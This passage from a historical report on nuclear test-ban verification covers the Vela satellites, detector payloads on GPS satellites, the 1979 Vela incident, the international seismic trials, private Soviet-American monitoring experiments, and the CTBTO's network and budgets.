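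Such a division can easily cause delays, since changing a detector may also require changing the spacecraft. The agencies dealt with this through a small joint technical group that included some of the equipment's designers. Axtelle and Potter write that the group could act at once on decisions that would have taken much longer through the normal chain of command. Both were Air Force officers publishing through the office that ran the programme, so their account probably reflects some pride, but the satellites did perform very well. Even the least successful of the first six lasted ten times its six-month design life.

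TRW's contract probably helped make the satellites reliable. Its fee could range from 1.55 percent for poor work to 14.9 percent for excellent performance and cost control, and depended partly on how long the satellites worked as a pair in orbit. TRW had only one customer for this satellite, but the fee gave it a reason to make it reliable, much as the risk of losing customers does for an ordinary manufacturer.

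ARPA transferred the programme to the Air Force in March 1971, a year after the last of the six launches. The Air Force switched off the last satellite in September 1984. By then, according to *VELA* (1993), the twelve satellites had returned data on about 40 events. They had also led to the unexpected discovery of gamma-ray bursts from deep space. The most profitable commercial result was a machine for levelling solder with hot air, which two Sandia employees developed for Vela's components. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) cites a 1989 estimate that the machine saved industry about $250 million a year.

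### Passengers on other satellites

In the 1970s, the United States began putting the detectors on the Air Force's early-warning satellites, which were mainly for spotting missile launches, rather than building another dedicated series to replace the Vela satellites. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Cosmic custodians* (2022) dates the first detectors on GPS satellites to April 1980, and GPS satellites have carried them ever since.

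GPS turned out to be a very good host. The navigation system needs precise clocks and several satellites in view at once, and so does anyone trying to locate an explosion. For each satellite i that records the signal,

|x − s_i| = c(t_i − t_0)

where x is the position of the explosion, s_i the position of the satellite, c the speed of light, t_i the time at which the signal arrived and t_0 the time of the explosion. As with an earthquake, there are four unknowns, so in general it takes four satellites to solve for them. The calculation is GPS navigation in reverse, and it needs no travel-time tables because light in space has a constant speed. A timing error of one microsecond is equivalent to about 300 metres.

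From the distance R to an explosion in space and the X-ray energy F that reached each square metre of the sensor, analysts can calculate the explosion's total X-ray output, E = 4πR²F, and then estimate its yield. The GPS satellites also carry bhangmeters and radio antennas. The antennas detect the strong radio pulse produced when gamma rays from a nuclear explosion knock electrons loose from the air and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths.

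The host programme pays for the spacecraft, its power supply and the launch, and it replaces old satellites because soldiers and civilians need navigation. A treaty-monitoring office with its own satellites would have to justify the expense of each new generation. Sharing also works best when the added detectors require few changes to the spacecraft. On three of the 24 GPS satellites in the early 1990s, the laboratories replaced the X-ray detector with a radiation monitor that used an identical connection, so the spacecraft's manufacturer did not have to change anything. Anyone hoping to run AI monitoring on existing data-centre equipment would face a similar problem of designing it to require few changes to that equipment.

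Cheap transport is part of the explanation, but the armed forces also want the data because commanders in a nuclear war would need to know where bombs had exploded. HigherGov's *NUDET Detection System (SPACE)*, a summary of Pentagon budget documents, lists treaty monitoring as one of five missions, alongside attack warning, managing nuclear forces, space control and a classified mission. The detectors could therefore have kept their funding even if every test-ban treaty had collapsed.

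The politics of 1963 also helped. According to Conner, the United States made four safeguards a condition of ratifying the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The safeguards included surveillance of foreign tests, readiness to resume American tests in the atmosphere, and active nuclear laboratories. The satellite work contributed to all four, which gave people who distrusted the treaty their own reasons to fund that work.

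A serious drawback of hosting is that the satellite's owner can decide not to carry the detectors. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) called the future of the detectors on new GPS and early-warning satellites "highly uncertain". Plans for at least the first two new early-warning satellites did not include the standard detectors. The warning drew on a briefing from NNSA, which pays for the sensors and had an interest in raising the alarm, but the risk was real enough that the Air Force reportedly signed a written commitment to carry them on GPS. Congress had also passed a law, cited in HigherGov's *NUDET Detection System*, that requires the government to keep its detection capability at or above the 2008 level.

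The detector program has continued. Sandia National Laboratories' *Space-based nuclear detonation detection mission endures* reports that the last of eight detectors in the current GPS series reached orbit in May 2025, and that the next series, after twelve years of design and testing, should begin flying in 2027. Los Alamos also has three newer payloads on satellites in high orbit. Each takes about four and a half years to build, and the laboratory cannot make many more because manufacturers have stopped producing some of the parts. Although the detectors share satellites with other equipment, the government is their only buyer and must still pay to redesign them.

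### What the sensors cost

Early budgets make it hard to separate the satellites from the rest of Vela, and the Atomic Energy Commission had its own budget for the sensors. Later figures are clearer:

| Budget year | Payer | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Energy Department | $45.1 million | Development of satellite systems for test-ban monitoring | National Research Council |
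| 2025 | Energy Department | $309.5 million | Building satellite sensors, plus seismic and radionuclide research | Department of Energy |
| 2025 | Space Force | $83.4 million | Development, integration and ground systems | HigherGov |

According to the National Research Council's earlier figures, almost two-thirds of the Energy Department's $69.6 million for test-ban research in 1997 went to satellites, about four times seismology's share. The 2025 amount comes from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, which requests $318.4 million for 2027. Because this budget line also includes ground-based research, the closest match in 1997 is the whole $69.6 million. On that basis, spending has slightly more than doubled after inflation, although the two budgets may divide the work differently.

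Together the two agencies had about $393 million for 2025. That excludes the GPS satellites and the rockets that launch them, which other budgets cover. A government without a fleet of suitable satellites would have to pay far more to copy the sensor programme.

### Spy satellites and commercial images

Verification had even less to do with the origin of photographic satellites. The CIA and the Air Force ran Corona, which used Discoverer as its cover story, to find out what weapons the Soviet Union had. After a series of failures, Corona began returning film in August 1960, in parachuted capsules that aircraft caught in mid-air. The pictures helped show that the Soviet Union had fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared.

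The SALT I agreements relied on this capability twelve years later, in 1972. They limited missile launchers and left each side to check the other with its own national technical means, which both promised not to obstruct. Negotiators could accept limits on missile silos and submarines because satellites could already count them. Relying on existing satellites adds little expense to a treaty, but it restricts what the treaty can cover, because a photograph can show a silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside.

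Mapmakers, farmers, insurers and news organisations now buy satellite images. In 1999 an American company launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite that could show objects about a metre across. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial images to find more than a hundred missile silos under construction in western China. Governments still have considerable influence over the supply of the sharpest images. During the war in Afghanistan in 2001, for example, the United States bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country. Even so, a verification body can now buy images that only superpowers once had. It cannot buy nuclear detonation data in the same way, because private customers have no use for bhangmeters.

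### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979, two bhangmeters on a ten-year-old Vela satellite recorded a double flash somewhere over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. The light dimmed to a minimum after 5 milliseconds and reached its second peak after 53. This timing fits a small nuclear explosion, and later models suggested a yield of one or two kilotons. Suspicion fell on Israel, possibly working with South Africa. Both countries were parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so such a test would have violated it.

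The White House appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT to examine the evidence. In 1980 they concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Their main reason was a mismatch between the two sensors. One was more sensitive than the other, but their readings should keep a fixed relationship as the light from a distant flash rises and falls. The readings did so during the first pulse but not the second, which suggested a light source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

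Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, using documents that the government had since declassified. They point out that the two sensors' readings also drifted apart during a confirmed French test in 1974, because background sunlight changes as the satellite turns, and that in 1979 the drift began earlier. The panel had compared the flash with twelve known explosions, but only up to the point where the drift began, so the comparison could not show how unusual the 1979 signal was. A meteoroid also explains the signal poorly, since most of the debris would have flown away from the sensors' field of view.

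Wright and De Geer make a strong case against the meteoroid. Their explanation for the early drift is less certain, because it depends on how an ageing satellite behaved. A memory fault meant that the satellite lost the second half of every bhangmeter recording from 1972 to 1978, so there was no complete recording of a recent explosion to compare with the flash. No other satellite confirmed the flash. Two early-warning satellites with bhangmeters had a partly overlapping view but recorded nothing, perhaps because of cloud. Wright and De Geer also cite radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep that autumn as supporting evidence.

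More satellites with a clear view might have settled whether a bomb had exploded, but a bhangmeter cannot identify who set it off. The panel's verdict also meant the US government did not have to accuse anyone of breaking the treaty. Neither Israel nor South Africa has acknowledged a test.

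## International trials before a treaty existed

A US satellite recorded the double flash of September 1979, and an American panel decided what had probably caused it. Other governments had little data of their own for checking the panel's conclusion. By then, scientists from both sides of the Cold War had spent three years in Geneva designing a monitoring system for a treaty that did not yet exist. All members would be able to see the system's data.

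Sweden proposed the work. Console, Italy's expert in the talks, traces the idea to a meeting of seismologists in Geneva in July 1973. Two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson, left convinced that occasional meetings would never produce concrete results and that scientists needed a standing group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference, the main international forum for arms control talks, created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE).

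The group's task was to specify an international monitoring system: which existing or planned seismic stations to use, how to send their data, and what the data centres would do and cost. It had no power to negotiate. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, writes that the group kept to seismology "for political reasons" and that its work did not commit anyone to start negotiations. This made the group easy to join, since a government that opposed a test ban could send a seismologist to Geneva without conceding anything.

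The members met for four weeks a year, and hundreds of people at institutes in their home countries worked on stations and software between sessions. International bodies usually rotate the chair, but the GSE had only two chairmen in twenty years, both Swedes. Ulf Ericsson led it until he died in November 1982, and Dahlman took over the following February. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was scientific secretary throughout. Dahlman thinks this continuity kept the work consistent and focused. He is partly judging his own chairmanship, but the group's largest trial took years to plan and run, which would have been difficult with a new chairman every year.

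### The design of 1978

In its first report, in March 1978, the group proposed a network of more than fifty stations, an exchange of data over the telecommunication system that weather services already used, and international centres to process the data.

Analysts at each station would read the day's seismograms by eye and note the arrival time, amplitude and period of every signal. National centres would then send these figures, which the group called Level I data, by telex. Level II data were mainly waveforms, the recordings of ground motion, which a country would send only on request. Telex lines carried about 80 bits a second, enough for a list of numbers but far too slow for continuous recordings.

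The Western scientists of 1958 would have seen a weakness in this plan, because a state that reads its own seismograms can leave out a signal, and other states may then never think to ask for the waveform.

### Three worldwide tests

The group ran many small trials and three large ones. Ringdal and colleagues give the details:

| Test | Dates | Participation | What the stations sent | Data centres |
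|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Figures read from seismograms, over the weather network | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | The same figures, plus waveform segments over fast links | Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra, Washington |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, and waveforms on request from the others | Washington |

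The 1984 test gave the group useful practice, mostly on ordinary earthquakes, but showed that stations needed better and more uniform equipment.

Until then, the Soviet Union and its allies had insisted on moving in small steps, and for many years Soviet experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, a little over a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador, Viktor Israelyan, suggested that data centres could handle waveforms too, now that digital recording and communications had improved. The group published a revised design based on this idea in 1989.

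In the 1991 test, each of the four centres analysed the data, and they took turns merging the results into a single list. The group concluded that the final system should have only one centre. The waveforms came to about 3.1 megabytes a day, by Console's figures. The test-ban network now sends 36 gigabytes a day, almost 12,000 times as much.

For the third test, the group divided the stations into two tiers. About 50 primary stations would send waveforms continuously, and 100 or more auxiliary stations would send theirs on request to help locate an event more precisely. Computers and analysts at the centre in Arlington, Virginia, would do the work that the 1978 design had left to each station.

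With so much data arriving, the centre needed a better way to work out which signals came from the same event. The usual software started from a trial location and searched through combinations of arrivals. In 1989 NORSAR's scientists developed a method that instead covers the map with a grid and checks every point. For a grid point x and a possible event time t_0, the computer calculates

S(x, t_0) = Σ b(t_i − t_0 − T(d_i))

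where t_i, d_i and T are the arrival time, distance and travel time from the equation for locating an earthquake. In the simplest version, b is 1 if the signal arrived within a few seconds of the expected time and 0 if it did not, so S counts the stations whose recordings fit an event at that place and time. If S is high enough, the computer declares an event. The worldwide grid had 2,562 points, roughly one every 450 kilometres. During the third test the centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day.

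NORSAR's scientists also developed threshold monitoring, a method for times when the network detects nothing. It uses the signal levels at each station to calculate the largest explosion that could have gone undetected at a chosen site. Analysts can then concentrate on the periods when, for example, waves from a distant earthquake might have hidden a sizeable test.

After the first year, NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reported that a single centre could handle the data, and that in regions with enough stations the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. Elsewhere, there were too few stations to tell. Recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected, and often depended on another country's money or technical help. The group had planned for 58 primary stations but had 42 after a year and 43 at the end.

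The system also could not yet locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres in all continental areas, as the group wanted. The CTBT later set the same figure as the largest area that inspectors may search. Methods for proving that nobody had altered the data needed more work, almost forty years after the Geneva experts had worried about technicians switching the wires on a seismograph. Ringdal was assessing a project he helped to lead, but his frankness about its failures makes the successes he reported more credible.

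The International Monitoring System (IMS) kept the three main parts of the 1978 plan: a worldwide network, a shared data exchange and central processing. Continuous waveforms, two tiers of stations and a single centre came later, as computers and communications improved. The Arlington centre stayed open until March 2000 while the CTBTO built its own in Vienna, and the United States then donated the software.

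### Who paid for the trials

Participation was voluntary, and governments paid for it from their national budgets. The United States paid the most. It funded many of the communication links from stations abroad and the prototype data centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. At that rate, the centre would have cost about $155 million over its five years of operation, not counting earlier development. The total for all the trials is much harder to establish, because dozens of countries paid for their own stations and experts.

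Smaller countries could contribute a lot for little money. From 1995 Norway's foreign ministry gave NORSAR 0.8 million kroner a year, roughly $125,000, for its work in the GSE. But NORSAR could never afford to host a data centre, and it still depended on ARPA to fund most of its other test-ban work. ARPA had paid about six million kroner a year from 1984 to 1987 to build and run the NORESS array and develop its software.

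In November 1993, just before the treaty negotiations began, Congress decided that ARPA should stop concentrating on experimental arrays because the technology was mature. ARPA offered to transfer three arrays to Norway, along with their running costs, over two years. NORSAR asked the foreign ministry for a general programme of ten million kroner a year, and the ministry refused. NORSAR eventually found money in a ministry plan mainly for nuclear safety and contamination in northwest Russia. Its contract grew from 2.1 million kroner in 1995 to 8.2 million in 1998. As with the American universities, the research money shrank before the permanent system was finished.

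### Private stations near the test sites

The GSE tested a system that needed many governments to cooperate. In 1986 a private American organisation put seismometers near the main Soviet test site, something American diplomats had failed to arrange since 1958.

In *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*, Thomas Cochran (2026) recalls his plan to expose secret American nuclear tests by placing seismometers around the Nevada test site. He was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. He realised that nobody would fund a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union, so a colleague suggested placing seismometers in both countries. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing and challenged the United States to follow, but the Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and said nobody could verify it.

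In May 1986 the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, represented by Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. Cochran and the NRDC's chairman then met with funders in New York and secured half a million dollars from each of three foundations. More money followed, and the eventual donors included the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund.

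Velikhov had signed without all the permissions he needed. The Americans arrived in Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and then learned that they could not go to the test site. To get around this, both sides signed a memorandum stating that the research did not need to record nuclear weapons tests. On 9 July the team set up its first station at Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the site.

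*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the three stations in Kazakhstan. At each one, workers drilled a borehole 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, where the team expected less noise than at the surface. The instruments produced about six kilobytes of data a second, 600 times what a telex line could carry, so a computer at the station picked out the seismic events and cut the average to between 75 and 225 bytes a second.

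The scientists wanted to learn how waves travel through the region's rock. Seismologists suspected that this rock absorbed less energy than the rock around the Nevada site, which would explain why equal explosions looked larger in Kazakhstan. Within two weeks, the first station recorded a magnitude 4.6 earthquake 626 kilometres away, with clear signals at up to 30 cycles a second. A cavity muffles such high frequencies less than low ones, so they give nearby stations a better chance of detecting a hidden test.

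In 1987 the team set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons near the Soviet site while three members of Congress watched. The matching stations in California and Nevada opened in April 1988, about a year late. According to Cochran, the Pentagon refused visas to the Soviet scientists unless they first attended a presentation on the US government's preferred way of measuring explosions. Congress later moved the project to the Air Force, which paid the scientists to continue for another year or two.

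The project weakened the old argument that Moscow would never accept foreign monitoring equipment on its soil, but it did not persuade Washington to join the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. Private donors could pay for the project because they did not need approval from an administration that disliked test bans. The initial $1.5 million was only a twentieth of what the prototype data centre later cost in a year. It would have bought very little if Velikhov had not been willing to take risks with his own government.

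### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and for years some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The Pentagon's answer was CORRTEX, the subject of the presentation in the visa dispute. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a borehole beside the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. An instrument at the surface keeps sending electrical pulses down the cable and timing their reflections from the crushed end:

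L = v × τ / 2

where L is the length of cable still intact, v the speed of the pulse and τ the time it takes to go down and back. The shrinking length shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. In the same rock, an explosion eight times as large pushes the shock twice as far in twice the time, so its speed reveals the yield.

CORRTEX avoids most of the uncertainty about how seismic waves travel, but inspectors need to know about the explosion in advance and have access to a hole right next to the bomb. It can therefore check a declared test against a yield limit but can't find a secret one.

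In 1988 each government let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions in this way, on 17 August in Nevada and on 14 September in Kazakhstan. Ringdal and colleagues use the two explosions to show why the Americans had been suspicious. The yields were similar, but the P waves at the NORESS array in Norway gave a magnitude of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one, which means the Soviet explosion produced about 60 times as much ground motion there. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the test sites, because the rock under NORESS focuses waves from Kazakhstan.

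NORSAR's scientists had a better measure, the Lg wave, which travels through the Earth's crust and is less sensitive to local differences under the test site. They immediately used it to estimate the Soviet yield, and the result was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Cochran recalls seismologists saying that seismic measurements were more accurate than those from the cable, though he does not know whether that is true.

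The argument over yields died down, and the 1974 treaty took effect in 1990. The joint measurement seems to have helped because the dispute was about a number that both sides could measure. It also brought the two countries' weapons scientists to each other's test sites, and some of them later ran the cooperation between nuclear laboratories in the 1990s.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test ways to verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but no tests followed. The next spring, Cochran and Velikhov decided to run a test themselves. A Soviet academician had claimed that radiation detectors could find a warhead from kilometres away, while American and Soviet scientists had estimated in a joint study that the range was tens of metres.

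Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) describes how the Soviet navy anchored the cruiser Slava off Yalta on 5 July 1989 with one nuclear missile aboard. Gorbachev had reportedly overruled the head of a weapons laboratory to make the warhead available. The US government opposed the experiment, which Cochran complained about later that year.

The Americans brought germanium detectors, which measure the energy of gamma rays precisely enough to identify the materials that emit them. Cochran gave the equipment's cost as $70,000 in one account and $100,000 in another. One of the two detectors broke on the way. The team held the other about 70 centimetres from the warhead. They had permission to record for ten minutes, but by adding time for "setup and calibration" they collected about 24 minutes of data while a KGB officer watched. The readings showed plutonium, as well as uranium that had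 been in a reactor.

Soviet teams tried other methods. Helicopters with neutron detectors detected the warhead from about 70 metres away. A truck-mounted gamma detector on a ship alongside detected the Slava but could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel. A second truck-mounted detector, on shore, was too far away to detect anything. Both sides agreed that shielding, or a nearby reactor, could make a warhead almost impossible to find.

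The measurement also revealed more than the Americans had expected. They thought the recording was too short to show the warhead's design, but Soviet weapons scientists disagreed. Cochran later heard that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had worked out the warhead's general type by comparing the recording with known American designs. He considered this harmless, but a government with a more sensitive design might not.

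Soon afterwards Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both countries take tactical nuclear weapons off their surface ships. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove them anyway, and Gorbachev followed within days. Both acted without a treaty or any joint verification. The verification problem was no closer to being solved than in 1989, but with the Cold War ending, Washington no longer considered it a reason to wait.

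### Did the trials make the test ban possible?

VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) argues that the GSE helped keep the idea of a test ban alive when there was little political appetite for one. VERTIC, a London research organisation, was then exploring a similar group for nuclear disarmament, so it had a reason to see the GSE as a success. The claim fits the 1980s better than the group's early years, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a test ban from 1976 to 1979.

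The dates suggest that the treaty's timing depended on politics. The group had a basic design in 1978 and had tried it out worldwide by 1984, but the conference did not start negotiating until 1994. By then the Cold War was over, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. The third and most realistic trial began a year after the negotiations did, so its results cannot have prompted them.

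The trials had much more influence on the talks themselves. In December 1993 the conference agreed that the negotiators would take the GSE's work into account. They adopted its plan for a data centre and chose most of the primary seismic stations from those in the third test. The conference finished the treaty in under three years, whereas the talks that began in 1958 lasted five and never settled how to monitor underground tests. Better relations between the powers explain part of the difference, but the negotiators of the 1990s also had a working network to examine.

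The other monitoring methods are a fairer comparison, since the same people negotiated them at the same time. There was little shared experience outside seismology, so the experts first had to teach one another what underwater microphones, air-pressure sensors and radioactivity detectors could do. The negotiators still included all three in the treaty, so a technology did not need twenty years of international trials to be accepted. But as Dahlman points out, two of these methods, air-pressure sensing and radioactive gas detection, were still at an early stage, and most of their development came after the treaty was written. The negotiators left out a dedicated satellite system because it would have cost too much.

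Good monitoring has not been enough to bring the treaty into force. All 44 countries listed in the treaty must ratify it first, and several have not. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), attributes this to political and institutional obstacles. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the arms control specialist Pierce Corden notes that verification was only one of the issues. Senators also wanted to know whether American nuclear weapons would remain reliable without testing, which monitoring could not show.

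## Building and maintaining the test-ban monitoring network

The CTBT requires its verification system to be working on the day the treaty enters into force, so the signatories had to build it before the last ratifications. In November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, they set up an organization in Vienna to do the work. It is formally still a Preparatory Commission, but it goes by CTBTO, the name of the permanent organization meant to replace it. Its staff started work in March 1997 and now run most of a worldwide network, though the treaty is not yet in force.

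### From sensor to bulletin

When it is complete, the International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations record waves in the ground. Hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans, where sound travels so far that eleven stations can cover the world. Infrasound stations measure sound waves in the air that are too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter air and check the filters for radioactive particles. Half of them are also due to have equipment for detecting radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test. The laboratories analyse samples from the radionuclide stations. Of the evidence the system collects, only these samples can prove that an explosion was nuclear.

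The table's certification figures come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and its figures for the share of expected data that stations delivered come from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Certification is the CTBTO's formal finding that a facility meets its technical requirements.

| Type | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
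|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.5% |
| Xenon equipment at radionuclide stations | 40 | 26 | 87.3% |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | not applicable |

A computer at each station authenticates the data before sending them, so altering them in transit leaves a trace. This solves only part of the problem that worried the Western scientists in 1958, because the computer would also authenticate false data from a rewired sensor. The CTBTO's yearly calibration of seismic and infrasound stations offers some protection against this, but it relies on help from the local operators.

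The data then travel to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, mobile and land links. The contractor's target is for the links to work 99.5 percent of the time. In 2025 they worked 96.6 percent of the time, mostly because of long power cuts and building work at some stations. Excluding those stations, the figure was 99.6 percent.

In Vienna, software groups the signals into events. In 2025 the members' technical working group approved a new program for this step, NET-VISA, which uses Bayes' rule:

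P(events | signals) ∝ P(signals | events) × P(events)

P(events) is the probability of a set of events before considering the signals, based on the long-term record. P(signals | events) is the probability that those events would have produced the signals the stations recorded. The grid method from the 1980s counted the stations whose recordings fitted an event. The Bayesian method also considers stations that recorded no signal, so an event becomes less probable if a nearby station should have detected it and did not. In principle, a record made up mostly of earthquakes could lower the estimated probability of an explosion in a region with few earthquakes, which is a good reason to have people check the results. Analysts correct the computer's list and issue the final version as the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

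If a radionuclide station finds something suspicious, other software uses weather data to work out where the air came from. The CTBTO (2026) explains in a public leaflet that, within hours, all signatories learn the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected nuclear explosion. Findings about radioactivity come later.

Each state, not the CTBTO, judges whether an event was a nuclear test, usually through a national data centre that receives the raw data and the bulletins. This keeps an international secretariat from having to accuse one of its members. But a state with no seismologists has to trust another government's reading of the data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 signatories set up or revive a national data centre and has supplied equipment to 19.

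Once in force, the treaty would also allow inspectors to search a suspicious site. Until then they can only practise, and the CTBTO scheduled a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first of its kind since 2014.

### Thirty years of construction

The CTBTO's record of certifications begins in 2000. *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) gives the number of facilities at the time of each North Korean nuclear test, which shows how the network grew. Pérez Campos directs the CTBTO division that runs the stations.

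| Date | Facilities, out of 337 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 180 | Installed |
| May 2009 | 252 | Installed |
| February 2013 | 286 | Installed |
| January 2016 | 301 | Installed |
| September 2017 | 304 | Installed |
| December 2025 | 307 (293 stations and 14 laboratories) | Certified |

The last row uses a stricter standard, because the CTBTO calls a station installed as soon as testing can start. Even so, growth clearly slowed. The network gained about 27 facilities a year between the first two dates and about four a year between 2013 and 2017. From the middle of 2023 to the end of 2025, the CTBTO certified only two more stations. It took about ten years from the treaty's signing to install the first half of the network and another eleven to reach 90 percent.

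At the end of 2025, 28 stations still lacked certification. Eight of them were complete, two were under construction, and contracts for five were being negotiated. Work on the other 13 had not started.

The CTBTO explains the delays only in general terms. Many sites are remote and hard to reach, and equipment gets stuck in customs. The organization has signed agreements with only 50 of the 89 host countries, and 42 of those are in force. These agreements exempt its equipment from taxes and duties, which matters because it handled 381 shipments in 2025. But the CTBTO also credits recent progress in some countries to "political agreements and successful outreach activities", which suggests that the main obstacle in those countries was getting permission. Engineering problems are a less likely explanation, since every type of station on the list already works elsewhere.

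### What the network has cost

From 1997 to 2025, the CTBTO's budgets totaled $1.77 billion plus €1.18 billion, or $3.15 billion at the July 2025 exchange rate. This official total, from CTBTO documents, covers money budgeted rather than spent and is not adjusted for inflation. About 80 percent went to verification and most of the rest to administration and diplomacy.

Only $558 million, or 18 percent, of what members have put into the organization so far paid for installing and upgrading stations. That is about $1.7 million for each of the 337 planned facilities. These figures exclude whatever host governments spent on their own stations that later joined the network. A budget for the equipment alone would therefore have left out more than four-fifths of members' contributions.

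The CTBTO's 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, which it counts as $139.3 million because it values a euro at one dollar. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the total was about $149 million. The 2026 budget has the same official total. Spending in 2025 reached $158 million, partly because members had let the organization keep some of an earlier surplus.

The whole organization costs $139.3 million a year, or about $413,000 for each of the 337 facilities. That average includes shared expenses such as the data centre and legal staff, so it is not the cost of running a station. It also excludes the upkeep of the auxiliary seismic stations, which the treaty leaves to the host countries.

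At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts. The data centre division employed 103 of them, the station division 78 and the inspection division 33, while 107 worked outside verification. The Geneva experts' plan of 1958 would have needed around 5,000 people for its land stations alone. Automatic stations and fast data links have made most of those jobs unnecessary. Local operators still look after the IMS stations, but the CTBTO's staff numbers don't include them.

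### Rebuilding the data centre's software

By 2014, staff had spent sixteen years replacing parts of the data centre's original American software one at a time. The resulting system contained duplicate code and outdated technology and was becoming hard to maintain, so the CTBTO planned to rebuild most of it.

At Sandia, Prescott and Harris (2014) estimated the cost of the reengineering in *IDC Reengineering Phase 2 & 3 (RP2 & RP3) Cost Estimate Summary*. They started from the number of lines of code in the similar American system and reduced it to allow for duplicate and unused code. They then used a commercial model to estimate the hours of work from the size of the software, and applied Sandia's labour rates to those hours. They gave each uncertain input a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and ran the model many times with different combinations. In 80 percent of the runs, the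 cost was $126.0 million or less.

Prescott and Harris also calculated a much lower price of $44.9 million. The US Air Force was about to modernize its own data centre for monitoring tests, and they assumed that the two systems could share three-quarters of their code.

A few months later, Harris and Huelskamp (2015) estimated in *IDC Reengineering Phase 2 & 3 US Industry Standard Cost Estimate Summary* that an ordinary American software company would charge $124 million for the work. At their rate of $22,800 per worker per month, that would pay for roughly 450 person-years of labour. The two totals are very close, but they come from the same laboratory and the same commercial model, so the second adds little confidence to the first.

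The higher price was almost equal to the CTBTO's annual budget, and to more than a fifth of what it has ever spent on installing and upgrading stations. The organization chose the cheaper option and is building on software donated by the US government. The work was due to finish in 2021 under Sandia's schedule, but it was still going on in 2025, with 25 national data centres testing the new screens for analysts and major milestones due in 2026. Sharing the cost with a large member probably saved the CTBTO tens of millions of dollars, but it made the organization's timetable depend on an American project that it does not control.

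### Ageing stations

When a station's equipment reaches the end of its service life, the CTBTO replaces or largely renovates it, a process it calls recapitalization. In 2025 it had 62 such projects under way and completed 13. At that pace, it would take more than twenty years to recapitalize every station once.

To save money, the organization keeps reliable components running past their planned lifetimes and gives priority to components that fail often or whose failure would put a station out of action for a long time. This is sensible on a small budget, but it can't go on indefinitely. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, classify 36 percent of stations as needing recapitalization. Spare parts for the older equipment are running out, and specialized suppliers may disappear. They also warn that stations of similar age could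 fail at the same time, which is a real danger because the CTBTO installed 72 facilities in less than three years between 2006 and 2009.

Perez Campos and Grobbelaar conclude that the network has a "critical funding gap". They work for the CTBTO and so have an interest in increasing its budget. But the European Union, whose members pay a good part of the bill, expresses a similar concern in its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) about the growing "technical debt", meaning replacements that the CTBTO has put off.

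The two CTBTO scientists suggest, as one remedy, relying more on member states' own equipment and voluntary help. This would be cheap, but it would make the shared system more dependent on the wealthier governments, and the system is useful mainly because other states don't have to trust what those governments report.

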